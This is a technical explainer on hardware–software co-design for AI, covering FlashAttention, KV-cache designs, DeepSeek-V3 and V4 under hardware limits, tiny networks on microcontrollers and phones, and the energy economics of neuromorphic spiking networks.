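The saving in traffic depends on the size of the SRAM. If the SRAM holds M numbers and each key has d numbers, a block covers roughly M/d tokens, so a sequence of N tokens needs about Nd/M blocks. The chip rereads all Nd numbers in the queries for each block, which makes the total traffic about N²d²/M. The standard method moves about N², so traffic falls by a factor of roughly M/d². With heads 64 numbers wide and 100 KB of SRAM, which holds 50,000 16-bit numbers, that factor is about 12.

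Dao and colleagues found that FlashAttention cut the data moved to and from the GPU's main memory ninefold, from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB for a forward and backward pass. The time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic by recalculating the tiles on the backward pass instead of storing them. They also proved that no exact attention method can move fundamentally less data for every size of SRAM.

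In 2022, FlashAttention trained the language model GPT-2 about three times as fast as common software. It beat the training speed record for another model, BERT-large, by just 15%, because that record already used highly tuned software and the texts were only 512 tokens long. Many earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time because they ignored memory traffic.

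FlashAttention does not change the model's results, so it is software tuning rather than co-design in the full sense. But it made longer texts practical to process, because the extra memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

### Rewriting FlashAttention for Blackwell

Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the unit that calculates exponentials unchanged. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys. The table gives the clock cycles each part takes, using the paper's speeds for each chip and assuming the GB300 multiplies matrices at the B200's rate.

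| GPU | Matrix multiplication | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 512 |

If a B200 did the matrix multiplication and the exponentials one after the other, its tensor cores would sit idle half the time. FlashAttention-4 works on two tiles at once, computing the exponentials for one during the matrix multiplication for the other. It also moves 10% to 25% of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. The error is too small to matter after rounding to BF16. It corrects the running totals only when the largest score has risen by a lot.

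With these changes, the kernel reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language whose compiler manages most of the hardware details. Nvidia has since added many of these techniques to its library, which now performs about as well.

Stashuk and colleagues then reached 1,787 trillion FLOP/s, or 79% of the peak, compared with 1,583 trillion for FlashAttention-4 in the same test. They chose the number to subtract from the scores in advance, so the totals never need correcting, and approximated the exponentials more crudely. These changes raised the largest relative error in the gradient for the queries from 0.24% to 1.5%, and scores outside a certain range give invalid results. They tested the kernel on random numbers and did not train a model with it.

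Their record is also for attention in which every token attends to the whole text. For the kind language models use, where each token attends only to earlier ones, the new kernel was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4 on the forward pass and 8% faster on the backward pass.

### Attention that stores less

FlashAttention does not shrink the KV cache. Doing that requires a different model. Patel and Singh describe the way a model stores keys and values as, in practice, a decision about memory bandwidth, and trace four designs:

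- In multi-head attention, the original design, every head has its own keys and values.
- In multi-query attention, all heads share one key and one value per token, at some cost in quality.
- In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares a key and a value. This keeps most of the quality, and the Llama models use it.
- In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, the model compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list. Patel and Singh report quality comparable to or better than that of multi-head attention.

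DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention. It has 61 layers and, according to the reference page *DeepSeek V4*, 128 heads. The table compares its cache with what the other designs would need in a model of the same shape, with 16-bit numbers and heads 128 numbers wide.

| Attention | Stored per layer for each token | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 128 keys and 128 values | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |
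| Multi-query | 1 key and 1 value | 31 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 8 keys and 8 values | 250 KB | 33 GB |
| Latent | One list of 576 numbers | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

Latent attention stores more than twice as much as multi-query attention, but each head can still have its own keys and values because it learns its own way to reconstruct them from the shared list. The reconstruction takes extra arithmetic, which adds little time during decode because most of the arithmetic units are otherwise idle. The chip also does more work with each fetch, since all 128 heads use the same list, whereas only eight heads share each key in Llama 3 70B.

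### DeepSeek-V3 and its restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. An H800 has the H100's speed at low precision, but its links to the other GPUs in the server carry 400 GB/s instead of 900. Zhao and colleagues describe how this and other hardware limits shaped the model and the system around it:

| Design choice | Limit it addresses | Reported effect |
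|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (37 billion of 671 billion weights per token) | Arithmetic | 250 billion FLOP per training token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Latent attention | Memory size and bandwidth | 70 KB of cache per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B |
| FP8 training | Arithmetic and memory | Half the memory of BF16 for weights |
| At most four servers per token | Links between servers | Up to half as much traffic between servers |
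| Predicting an extra token at each step | Decode speed | 1.8 times as many tokens per second |
| Two layers of network switches instead of three | Network cost | An estimated $4,390 per GPU instead of $7,500 |

The four-server limit is the clearest case of designing a model around its hardware. DeepSeek spread V3's 256 experts over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts on at most four of those servers. Data moves about four times as fast inside a server as between servers, so a token crosses the network only once for each server it needs, and the faster links inside the server then pass it to the right GPUs.

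If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the token would have to cross the network eight times. For 4,096 tokens of 7,168 FP8 numbers each, this would take 5.9 milliseconds at the 40 GB/s that DeepSeek achieved. V3's router can pick experts from at most four servers per token, which cuts the time to at most 2.9 milliseconds. This limit means the router cannot always choose the eight highest-scoring experts.

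The slow links inside each server also led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism during training. It used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and overlapped the arithmetic for some tokens with the communication for others.

The network still limits how fast V3 can answer. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the tokens to their experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer at 50 GB/s. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, so each layer takes at least 242 microseconds and all 61 take at least 14.8 milliseconds. The theoretical limit is therefore 67 tokens per second for each user, however fast the GPU calculates. With the 900 GB/s links of a GB200 rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200.

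### What DeepSeek asked chip makers to change

Some problems had no good solution in software, so Zhao and colleagues list changes they want in future chips:

- **More precise addition.** Hopper's tensor cores keep only 13 fraction bits when they add up FP8 products, which can destabilise the training of large models.
- **Scaling inside the tensor cores.** On Hopper, partial results have to move to other units to be multiplied by their scale factors.
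- **Separate circuits for communication.** During training, up to 20 of an H800's 132 processors were busy moving data instead of running the model.
- **Compression in the network hardware.** DeepSeek devised an 8-bit logarithmic format that was more accurate than FP8 in tests. It never used the format, because converting numbers to it and back could have added 50% to 100% to the communication time.
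- **Better error detection.** Current checks miss some faults that silently corrupt a training run.

Nvidia made the first two changes in Blackwell, which it announced more than a year before the paper came out. Nvidia was therefore not responding to DeepSeek's list, but the overlap suggests that both companies had found the same problems.

### How much did co-design save?

The largest saving in DeepSeek-V3 comes from mixture of experts, which cuts the arithmetic per token to about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's. It would do so on any chip, not just the H800.

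DeepSeek's GPUs averaged 432 trillion FLOP/s each, slightly below the 450 trillion in Meta's test, even though V3 did much of its arithmetic in the faster FP8 format. The hardware-specific work seems to have let DeepSeek reach ordinary speeds despite slow links and a type of model that usually runs less efficiently.

DeepSeek tested some of its choices separately. For example, it trained models of 16 and 230 billion weights in FP8 and found an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% compared with BF16. That is good evidence that FP8 did little harm to accuracy, but it does not show how much time FP8 saved.

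DeepSeek also trained V3 on two versions of its network and got almost identical speeds, 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens per day, so the new design doesn't slow training. But DeepSeek estimates that an ordinary two-layer network for 2,048 GPUs costs the same per GPU, so the new design would save money only in a larger cluster.

Zhao and colleagues did not test a full-size model without these choices because it would have been too expensive. They tested each technique on small models, then combined the techniques in one large run. So it is unclear how much longer V3 would have taken to train without them.

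V3's famous $5.6 million price does not settle the question either, because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, which would include the FP8 tests above. DeepSeek's original technical report, from December 2024, acknowledged this omission. It calculated the price by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final training by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At 273 billion tokens per day, 2,048 GPUs take about 180,000 GPU-hours to process a trillion tokens.

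The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of buying the hardware. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network alone costs about $9 million for a cluster of this size. Only part of that cost belongs to V3, because DeepSeek can use the cluster for many models. The $5.6 million is roughly the cost of repeating the run with a finished design, and developing the design cost more.

### DeepSeek's later models

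In its next major model, DeepSeek removed a limit that V3 had accepted to suit its hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that tokens can again go to any number of servers, after a redesign of how the system divides the work. V4 also stores its experts in FP4, which saves memory but no arithmetic time, since current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek points out that future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently, so V4 is partly designed for hardware that does not exist yet.

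V4's biggest change is to attention. V3 stores a separate entry in the KV cache for every token, while V4 merges neighbouring tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some layers merge four tokens into one entry and read only the most relevant entries, while others merge 128 tokens and read all the entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 10% of the KV cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

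Most of the remaining cache belongs to the layers that merge only four tokens. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives 14.1 GB for these layers and 0.5 GB for everything else, for 32 texts of 64,000 tokens each. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shrinks this part by letting several layers share one cache and storing it in FP4. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need 0.9 GB, whereas V3's cache would need 70 GB.

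V4.1-Flash is also built for agents, which read far more than they write. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most of the prompt can skip the upper half. As a result, the model uses 8 billion weights per token during prefill and 16 billion during decode.

DeepSeek reports that the V4.1-Flash base model matches the V4-Pro base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third as many weights. The company attributes this partly to better training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design. The smaller cache does follow directly from the design.

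Unusual models need new kernels to run quickly. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's inference software worked poorly with V4 at launch, and had to repair Nvidia's code for one of the model's new components. AMD's software also worked poorly in the first days but improved greatly within a month.

Huawei supported DeepSeek's V4 model from the day it was released. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* reports that the two companies worked together to run V4 on Huawei's full range of Ascend supernodes, which are large groups of linked AI chips. DeepSeek also tested its method for running communication and arithmetic at the same time on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The newsletter zerofuturetech, in *DeepSeek V4*, reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.7 times on both, and up to 1.96 times when quick answers matter most.

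Each speed-up is relative to slower software on the same chip, so similar speed-ups do not mean that the chips are equally fast. The speed-ups are also for inference only. DeepSeek does not say which chips it used to train V4, and zerofuturetech thinks they were almost certainly Nvidia's.

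## AI on phones, sensors and other embedded devices

A drone or doorbell camera has to work with the same memory, battery and cooling for its whole life, whereas a data-centre operator can add chips when a model outgrows one. The device often has to produce an answer within a fixed time too. A model that needs even 1% more memory than the device has will not run. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Machine Learning Systems Made Open-Source* (Tahoori, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that designers of embedded AI have to account for the hardware's limits from the start, including when they train the model.

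| Device | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 20 KB to 1 MB of SRAM | Milliwatts |
| High-end phone | 12 to 16 GB, shared by all apps | A few watts |
| Robot computer (Nvidia's Jetson Thor) | 128 GB | 40 to 130 W |
| Data-centre GPU (Nvidia's GB300) | 288 GB | Up to 1,400 W |

A microcontroller is a cheap computer on a single chip, used to run devices such as thermostats and sensors. A phone's neural processor is a small accelerator inside the main chip that shares memory and a few watts of power with the rest of the phone. The robot computer has almost half as much memory as the GB300 but reads it at about a thirtieth of the speed.

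### Fitting an image network into 256 KB

Most microcontrollers have no DRAM, so a neural network's weights stay in flash, the chip's permanent storage, and its activations, the numbers passed between layers, have to fit in SRAM. Software normally runs one layer at a time and keeps that layer's whole input and output in SRAM until the layer finishes.

MobileNetV2, a network that Google designed for phones, has 3.4 million weights. It slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a new filtered image, or channel. If every number takes one byte, three of its layers need the following (1 KB is 1,024 bytes):

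| Layer | Weights | Input | Output | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 864 | 224 × 224 × 3 | 112 × 112 × 32 | 539 KB |
| First expansion | 1,536 | 112 × 112 × 16 | 112 × 112 × 96 | 1,372 KB |
| Last convolution | 409,600 | 7 × 7 × 320 | 7 × 7 × 1,280 | 77 KB |

The expansion layer needs more than five times the SRAM of a 256 KB chip. Compressing its weights would not help, because it has hardly any. Shrinking the image to 96 × 96 pixels would cut peak memory use to 252 KB but discard four-fifths of the pixels. The network's weights would still take up 3.4 MB, too much for the 1 or 2 MB of flash on a typical chip, so the network has to become narrower as well.

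In *MCUNetV2*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) kept the full image by having their software run the early layers on one patch at a time, in a 4 × 4 grid. This cuts peak memory from 1,372 to 172 KB without changing the result. The filters also need pixels from just outside each patch, so the patches have to be 75 pixels wide instead of 56, and the overlap adds 10% to the network's arithmetic. They then moved some of the filtering from the early layers to later ones, which reduced the patches to 63 pixels and the extra arithmetic to 3%, with about the same accuracy.

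### Searching for a network that fits

Redesigning a network by hand for every chip is slow, so researchers automate it with hardware-aware architecture search. They define a search space of possible networks, a way to estimate what each would cost on the chip, and an objective that combines accuracy with cost. Khan, Srivastava and Arjunan (2026), in *ENAS*, score each network by

0.80 × accuracy + 0.15 × (1 − ∛(r × f × m)) + 0.05 × h

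where r, f and m are the fractions of the SRAM, flash and arithmetic budgets that the network uses. The bonus h is 1 if none of them exceeds 0.8, and otherwise 0. Suppose one network is 80% accurate and uses 90% of each budget, while another is 78% accurate and uses half. They score 0.655 and 0.749, so the search prefers the second. It rejects any network that exceeds a budget.

The search can rule out some cases before any network is trained. Every network it considers needs at least 7 bytes per pixel, 3 for the colour image and 4 for working space. A 64 × 64 image therefore needs at least 28 KB, too much for a chip with 20 KB of memory. Of the 72 combinations of chip and image size that Khan and colleagues considered, 19 failed this test.

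ENAS trains each candidate network briefly to predict its final accuracy, because fully training every one would take too long. With one pass over 30% of the data, the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with final accuracy. Three passes raised it to 0.71. The search was about twice as fast as that of an earlier tool, NanoNAS, and found networks that needed only 38% as much SRAM for the same accuracy. But they used more flash memory and arithmetic, and on average were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate.

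The number of operations in a neural network is often a poor guide to its speed. *MCUFlowNet* (Lin and Beysens, 2026) uses Arm's Ethos-U55, an accelerator for microcontrollers. The accelerator reaches more than 90% of its peak speed on ordinary convolutions with at least 32 channels, but at most about 10% on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single channel. MobileNetV2 relies on depthwise layers to save arithmetic, but on the Ethos-U55 such a layer saves time only if it does less than about a ninth of the arithmetic of the ordinary convolution it replaces. Lin and Beysens therefore left depthwise layers out of the network designs they searched. They estimated speed with Arm's compiler, and the estimates were within 2.1% of the times they measured on the board.

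One research team built a network that estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames, which helps a small drone avoid obstacles. They started from EdgeFlowNet, which needed 1,430 of the 1,434 KB of memory available, with memory use peaking at its output. The compiler can save memory by processing ordinary convolutions in strips, but it can't do this with the transposed convolutions that EdgeFlowNet used to enlarge its output. The researchers replaced them, which cut peak memory use by 18%, and then searched 23,328 variants, none of which could raise the peak again.

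The fastest variant took 93 milliseconds per frame instead of 164, with a 1.6% larger error. In simulated forest flights, it got the drone to its goal without a collision in 51.5% of trials, compared with 41.8% for EdgeFlowNet. When the researchers slowed it to EdgeFlowNet's pace, its success rate fell to 43.8%, so most of the gain probably came from reacting sooner. With only 194 trials per network, chance could explain some of the difference.

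Other searches run every candidate on the real device. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes one that sets hard limits on memory and response time but allows higher energy use if quality improves enough.

### What MCUNet gained from software and search

*MCUNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured the separate contributions of better software and a better network to accuracy on ImageNet, where a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The tests used a microcontroller with 320 KB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash.

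| | Existing software (CMSIS-NN) | Their own software (TinyEngine) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, shrunk to fit | 35.2% | 47.4% |
| Network found by search | 55.5% | 61.8% |

Software affects accuracy here because wasting less memory leaves room for a larger network. Better software alone added 12.2 points of accuracy, the search alone added 20.3, and the two together added 26.6. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, probably because both relieve the same shortage of memory. The chip stayed the same, so the experiment does not measure what a redesigned chip would add.

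The researchers began the search by comparing 108 combinations of image size and network width. They sampled networks from each, discarded those that did not fit, and chose the combination whose remaining networks did the most arithmetic, since more arithmetic usually means higher accuracy. They then trained one large network that contained all the candidates, so they could compare them without training each from scratch.

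The network that reached 61.8% accuracy had no time limit. Accuracy fell to 49.9% when the chip had to process 5 images per second, and to 40.5% at 10 images per second.

On a larger chip with 512 KB of SRAM and 2 MB of flash, MCUNet reached 70.7%, the first result above 70% on a commercial microcontroller. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports that this version used 498 KB of SRAM and 2,000 KB of flash, almost all of the chip's memory. MCUNetV2 raised the record to 71.8% a year later.

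### Searching for the network and the circuits together

On an FPGA, designers can change the circuits as well as the network. *A3C3* (Yildirim, Huang and Chen, 2026) reviews a series of projects that search for designs of both.

SkyNet is a neural network that detects objects from a drone. Its designers built a library of "bundles", short sequences of layers paired with the circuits to run them, and measured each bundle on the target hardware. They then used a search to stack copies of the best bundle and choose how many channels to use and where to shrink the image. Almost a third of the targets covered less than 1% of the picture, so the final network, which has 0.4 million weights, shrinks the image at only three points.

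In a 2019 design contest, SkyNet processed 25 images per second on an FPGA at 7.26 W, or 0.29 joules per image. Its predicted boxes had an average overlap of 0.716 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The next-best FPGA entry scored 0.101 lower. These results are stronger evidence than a team's own comparison because the contest used hidden test images.

SkyNet's designers chose the bundle first and the rest of the network later. A 2020 successor, EDD, makes all the choices at once by minimising

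accuracy loss(A, I) × performance loss(I) + β × C^(resources(I) − limit)

Here A is the network and I is its implementation, including the precision and the number of circuits working in parallel. The last term is a penalty that grows rapidly when a design needs more resources than the chip has. Gradients can't directly adjust a discrete choice, such as between a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 filter, so EDD blends the options and uses gradients to improve their proportions, just as training improves weights.

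EDD, which Chen also helped develop, produced networks that ran 1.1 to 1.53 times as fast as earlier ones on one type of FPGA design. On another type, they processed 1.45 times as many images, with higher accuracy. On GPUs, where the search could change settings such as precision but not the circuits, they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Yildirim and colleagues say EDD proves that joint search is better than designing one part after the other. But EDD was compared with other groups' designs, not with the same search done in two steps, so the results do not show how much the joint search contributed.

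The 2026 review extends the A3C3 label to two methods for language models:

- **Medusa** is a form of speculative decoding that replaces the separate draft model with small output layers added to the main model. On eight H200 GPUs, it raised the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 56 to 108 tokens per second per user.
- **SnapKV** keeps only the cache entries that the end of the prompt attends to most. It cut the memory for the KV cache by up to 8.2 times and made decoding up to 3.6 times as fast with 16,000 tokens of context.

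Both methods run on existing data-centre GPUs, so they adapt the model or its software to the hardware and leave the chip alone.

### Language models on phones

A phone usually runs a language model for one person, so it cannot batch requests. The phone's neural processor can speed up processing of the prompt, but memory bandwidth still limits how fast the model generates tokens.

Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, is small enough for a phone. Its 4.2 billion weights take up about 2.3 GB at 4 bits each, including the scale factors. The memory of a recent high-end phone delivers about 80 GB/s, so the phone could generate at most 35 tokens per second.

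Heat makes that speed hard to sustain. Low-power phone memory probably uses about as much energy per read as HBM, which takes 250 to 450 picojoules for 64 bits. At 80 GB/s, the phone makes 10 billion such reads per second, which would use 2.5 to 4.5 W, not counting arithmetic. Without a fan, a phone can shed only a few watts of heat continuously, so it has to slow down during long answers. The battery is less of a problem, since by the same estimate the memory reads for a 1,000-token answer would use 0.1% to 0.2% of a typical charge.

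Small models are better at reasoning than at recalling facts. In data collected by Epoch AI, Hunyuan-4B scores 61% on the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scores 52%, compared with 74% for o1-mini.

### How far consumer hardware lags behind the frontier

An Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU with 32 GB of memory, can run much larger models. Epoch AI sets aside 2 GB for software and 6.6 GB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text, which leaves room for about 40 billion weights at 4 bits. With answers of 20,000 tokens, the cache would grow to 15 GB and the limit would fall to about 25 billion weights. Models with more compact caches could be larger. The GPU's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s allows at most about 100 tokens per second for a model with 32 billion weights. The card draws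 up to 575 W.

Epoch AI found that the best open models of this size matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures based on standard tests, but 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Developers may tune small models for well-known tests, so the real lag is probably closer to 12 months.

That finding dates from August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists no newer version. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag for open models of any size at four months. But the largest open models, such as the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6, need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so this figure does not apply to models that run on a single gaming GPU.

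Open models that run on laptops with more memory have also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. Their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Because the memory limit stayed the same, most of the rise must come from better models and stronger compression. Apple did release faster chips in those years, although the article calls the hardware unchanged.

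### Incompatible software and ageing chips

A network that fits in a device's memory may still not run on it. Lin and Beysens tried four motion-estimation networks that were more accurate than theirs but could not deploy any of them on their board, even though two have only about half as many weights as their own fastest network. For MCUNet, Lin and colleagues ruled out networks like MobileNetV3 because microcontrollers could not efficiently calculate the simple function these networks apply between layers.

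According to Tahoori and colleagues, incompatible tools and proprietary interfaces separate model designers from chip designers. Most tools still require engineers to adapt a compressed model to the hardware by hand, and no common method translates a target such as accuracy into requirements for the chip.

Embedded chips also stay in use while models change. A car may be on the road for 15 years, and its owner cannot easily replace the processor. Arm announced the Ethos-U55 in 2020, when most small networks were convolutional. Its first microcontroller accelerator with built-in support for transformers, the Ethos-U85, came in 2024. Tailoring a network to one chip can also make it harder to move to another. EdgeFlowNet was built for Google's Edge TPU, and on the Ethos-U55 its output layers took up nearly all the memory. An FPGA avoids part of this problem because its owner can load new circuits,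 but its memory and power limits stay the same.

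## Neuromorphic chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a seventieth of the power rating of Nvidia's GB300. Neuromorphic chips copy two features of the brain that may help explain its low power use. They keep memory beside each processing element, and they do most of their work only when a signal arrives. Many of them run spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange spikes instead of numbers.

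### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The most common model of a spiking neuron is called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron keeps a running total, its potential V, which leaks away over time and changes when spikes arrive:

V(t) = β × V(t − 1) + the weights of all inputs that spike at step t

The constant β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the potential V that remains after each step. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to zero. Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 0.6 and B with a weight of 0.3.

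| Step | Inputs that spike | Left from the last step | Added | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | none |
| 3 | A and B | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.05 | **spike**, reset to 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
| 5 | A | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 | none |

Without the early spike in step 1, the potential in step 3 would have reached only 0.9 and the neuron would not have fired. The output therefore depends on when spikes arrive as well as how many there are.

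An input either spikes or does not, so the chip adds the weights of the inputs that spiked instead of multiplying each weight by an input value. It still multiplies by β, but only once per neuron at each step, whereas an ordinary network multiplies once per connection.

A single spike carries very little information, so many spiking networks represent a number by counting spikes over several steps. In five steps, a neuron can send from zero to five spikes. That makes six possible values, which an ordinary network could store in 3 bits.

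### When spikes save energy

Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons. An ordinary network does a million multiplications. If 5% of the inputs spike at a given step, an event-driven chip does 50,000 additions and skips the other connections. Its weights sit in SRAM beside the neurons that use them, so it also avoids fetching them from DRAM.

But five steps at this rate take 250,000 additions, and each one requires the chip to read a weight. The chip also has to route every spike to the right neurons, along with an address. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, calculated when the savings outweigh these costs. They paired each spiking network with an ordinary network of the same shape whose numbers have just enough bits to match the possible spike counts. Leaving out the small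 cost of updating each neuron, the spiking network uses less energy if

T × s × (E_spike + E_weight + E_add) < b × E_bit + E_weight + (1 − z) × E_mult

The left side is the energy per connection in the spiking network. T is the number of time steps, s is the fraction of inputs that spike at each step, and the three energies are for routing a spike, reading a weight and adding it. The right side is the energy per connection in the ordinary network, which sends b bits, reads the weight once, and multiplies and adds only when the input is not zero. z is the fraction of inputs that are zero.

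Yan and colleagues estimate that typical neuromorphic hardware uses 3 picojoules to route a spike to a neighbouring core, based on Intel's first Loihi chip. That is 55 times the energy of the addition the spike triggers. An ordinary network can send its numbers in a steady stream without addresses, which takes 0.25 picojoules per bit.

With five time steps, the matching number in an ordinary network has 3 bits and takes 0.75 picojoules to send, a quarter of the energy of one spike. The two networks therefore use equal energy for sending at a spike rate of 5%. The spiking network also reads fewer weights and does simpler arithmetic, which raises the break-even rate to 5.7%, assuming 4-bit weights and an ordinary network in which 80% of the values are zero. With 8-bit weights, the break-even rate is about 30% for one time step and about 8% for three.

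Real networks often spike more than this. Yan and colleagues measured the spike rates of VGG16, an image-recognition network, on a test with ten categories of picture, and put them into their energy model:

| Time steps | Spike rate | Accuracy | Energy relative to the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 93.1% | 2.24 |

The spiking network matched the ordinary network's energy use only with three steps, where it was about ten points less accurate than with five. Each ordinary network had nearly the same accuracy as its spiking counterpart, so the spiking networks used extra energy without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

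Processing many inputs together helps the ordinary network further. For a network with four time steps and a 10% spike rate, the spiking version uses less energy on single inputs if its spikes cross fewer than 0.46 links between cores on average. When both networks reuse each weight for a batch of 64 inputs, that limit falls to 0.05, because spikes save energy mainly by avoiding weight reads and a batch needs fewer reads per input.

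In the model, both networks run on similar chips with memory beside each core, so a spiking network on a neuromorphic chip could still use less energy than an ordinary network on a GPU. But an ordinary network with low-precision numbers might use even less energy on the neuromorphic chip.

### Training through a threshold

Ordinary training relies on gradients, which are a problem for spiking neurons because their output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. For example, if the threshold is 1, raising the potential from 0.75 to 0.76 does not change the output, because neither value produces a spike.

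Surrogate gradients get around the problem. The network sends real spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the software pretends that the threshold was a smooth curve. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, uses the slope

1 / (1 + 4 × (V − threshold)²)

A neuron at 0.75 gets a slope of 0.8, while one at 0 gets 0.2. Training therefore adjusts a neuron most strongly when it is close to spiking, where a small change is most likely to matter.

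The choice of curve affects how gradients grow. Liu's curve has a maximum slope of 1, while a common alternative reaches 2.5. In the worst case, ten layers of the alternative would multiply a gradient by almost 10,000. In a short test on an earlier version of the model, however, the two curves led to similar losses, and Liu's produced larger gradients on average.

Training is also slow because each potential depends on the one before it, so the software has to compute the steps in order. Liu trained a spiking language model with 194 million weights in about 16 hours on four GPUs. An ordinary model with 123 million weights took 3.5 hours on the same number of tokens and the same type of GPU.

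Many researchers avoid most of this work by converting a trained network. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and replaced the numbers entering its weight matrices with spike counts. They removed the leak because, they say, it makes training less stable, and they let each threshold adapt so that neurons are neither silent nor constantly active. Further training used about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what a comparable model would need from scratch.

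But counting spikes takes many steps. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so it needs up to 15 steps. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to three steps by making each step's spike worth twice as much as the previous step's, and by letting spikes be positive or negative. The number 5 then takes two spikes, one worth 1 and one worth 4, so the spikes are essentially binary digits.

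Another option is to represent a value by the time of a spike instead of the number of spikes. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2 in which each neuron fires at most once within a time window, and the moment it fires represents the value. The largest had 1.5 billion weights. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding and common sense, but were clearly worse at predicting text.

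### How the main digital designs differ

| System | Developer and year | Hardware | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | IBM, 2014 | One chip with 4,096 cores | 1 million neurons |
| Hala Point | Intel, 2024 | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | 1.15 billion neurons |
| Darwin Monkey | Zhejiang University, 2025 | 960 Darwin 3 chips | Over 2 billion neurons |
| SpiNNaker2 | University of Manchester and TU Dresden | 152 small Arm processors per chip | Depends on the software |
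| NorthPole | IBM, 2023 | One chip with 256 cores | 224 MB of memory |

TrueNorth runs spiking neurons in dedicated circuits and draws only about 70 milliwatts, but users cannot change the neurons' basic behaviour.

Intel's Loihi 2 is more flexible. Each core can run up to 8,192 neurons, and users can write a short program that sets how the neurons behave. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip's messages can carry values of up to 32 bits, so it can run networks that do not use plain spikes. The cores work independently within a time step, but all must finish before the next step begins.

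SpiNNaker2 goes furthest in this direction by simulating neurons in software. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nourse and Quinn, 2026) uses this flexibility to add a type of connection that multiplies two signals. Each processor has only about 92 KB for its neurons, their connections and their current state, so the more neurons it simulates, the fewer connections each can have.

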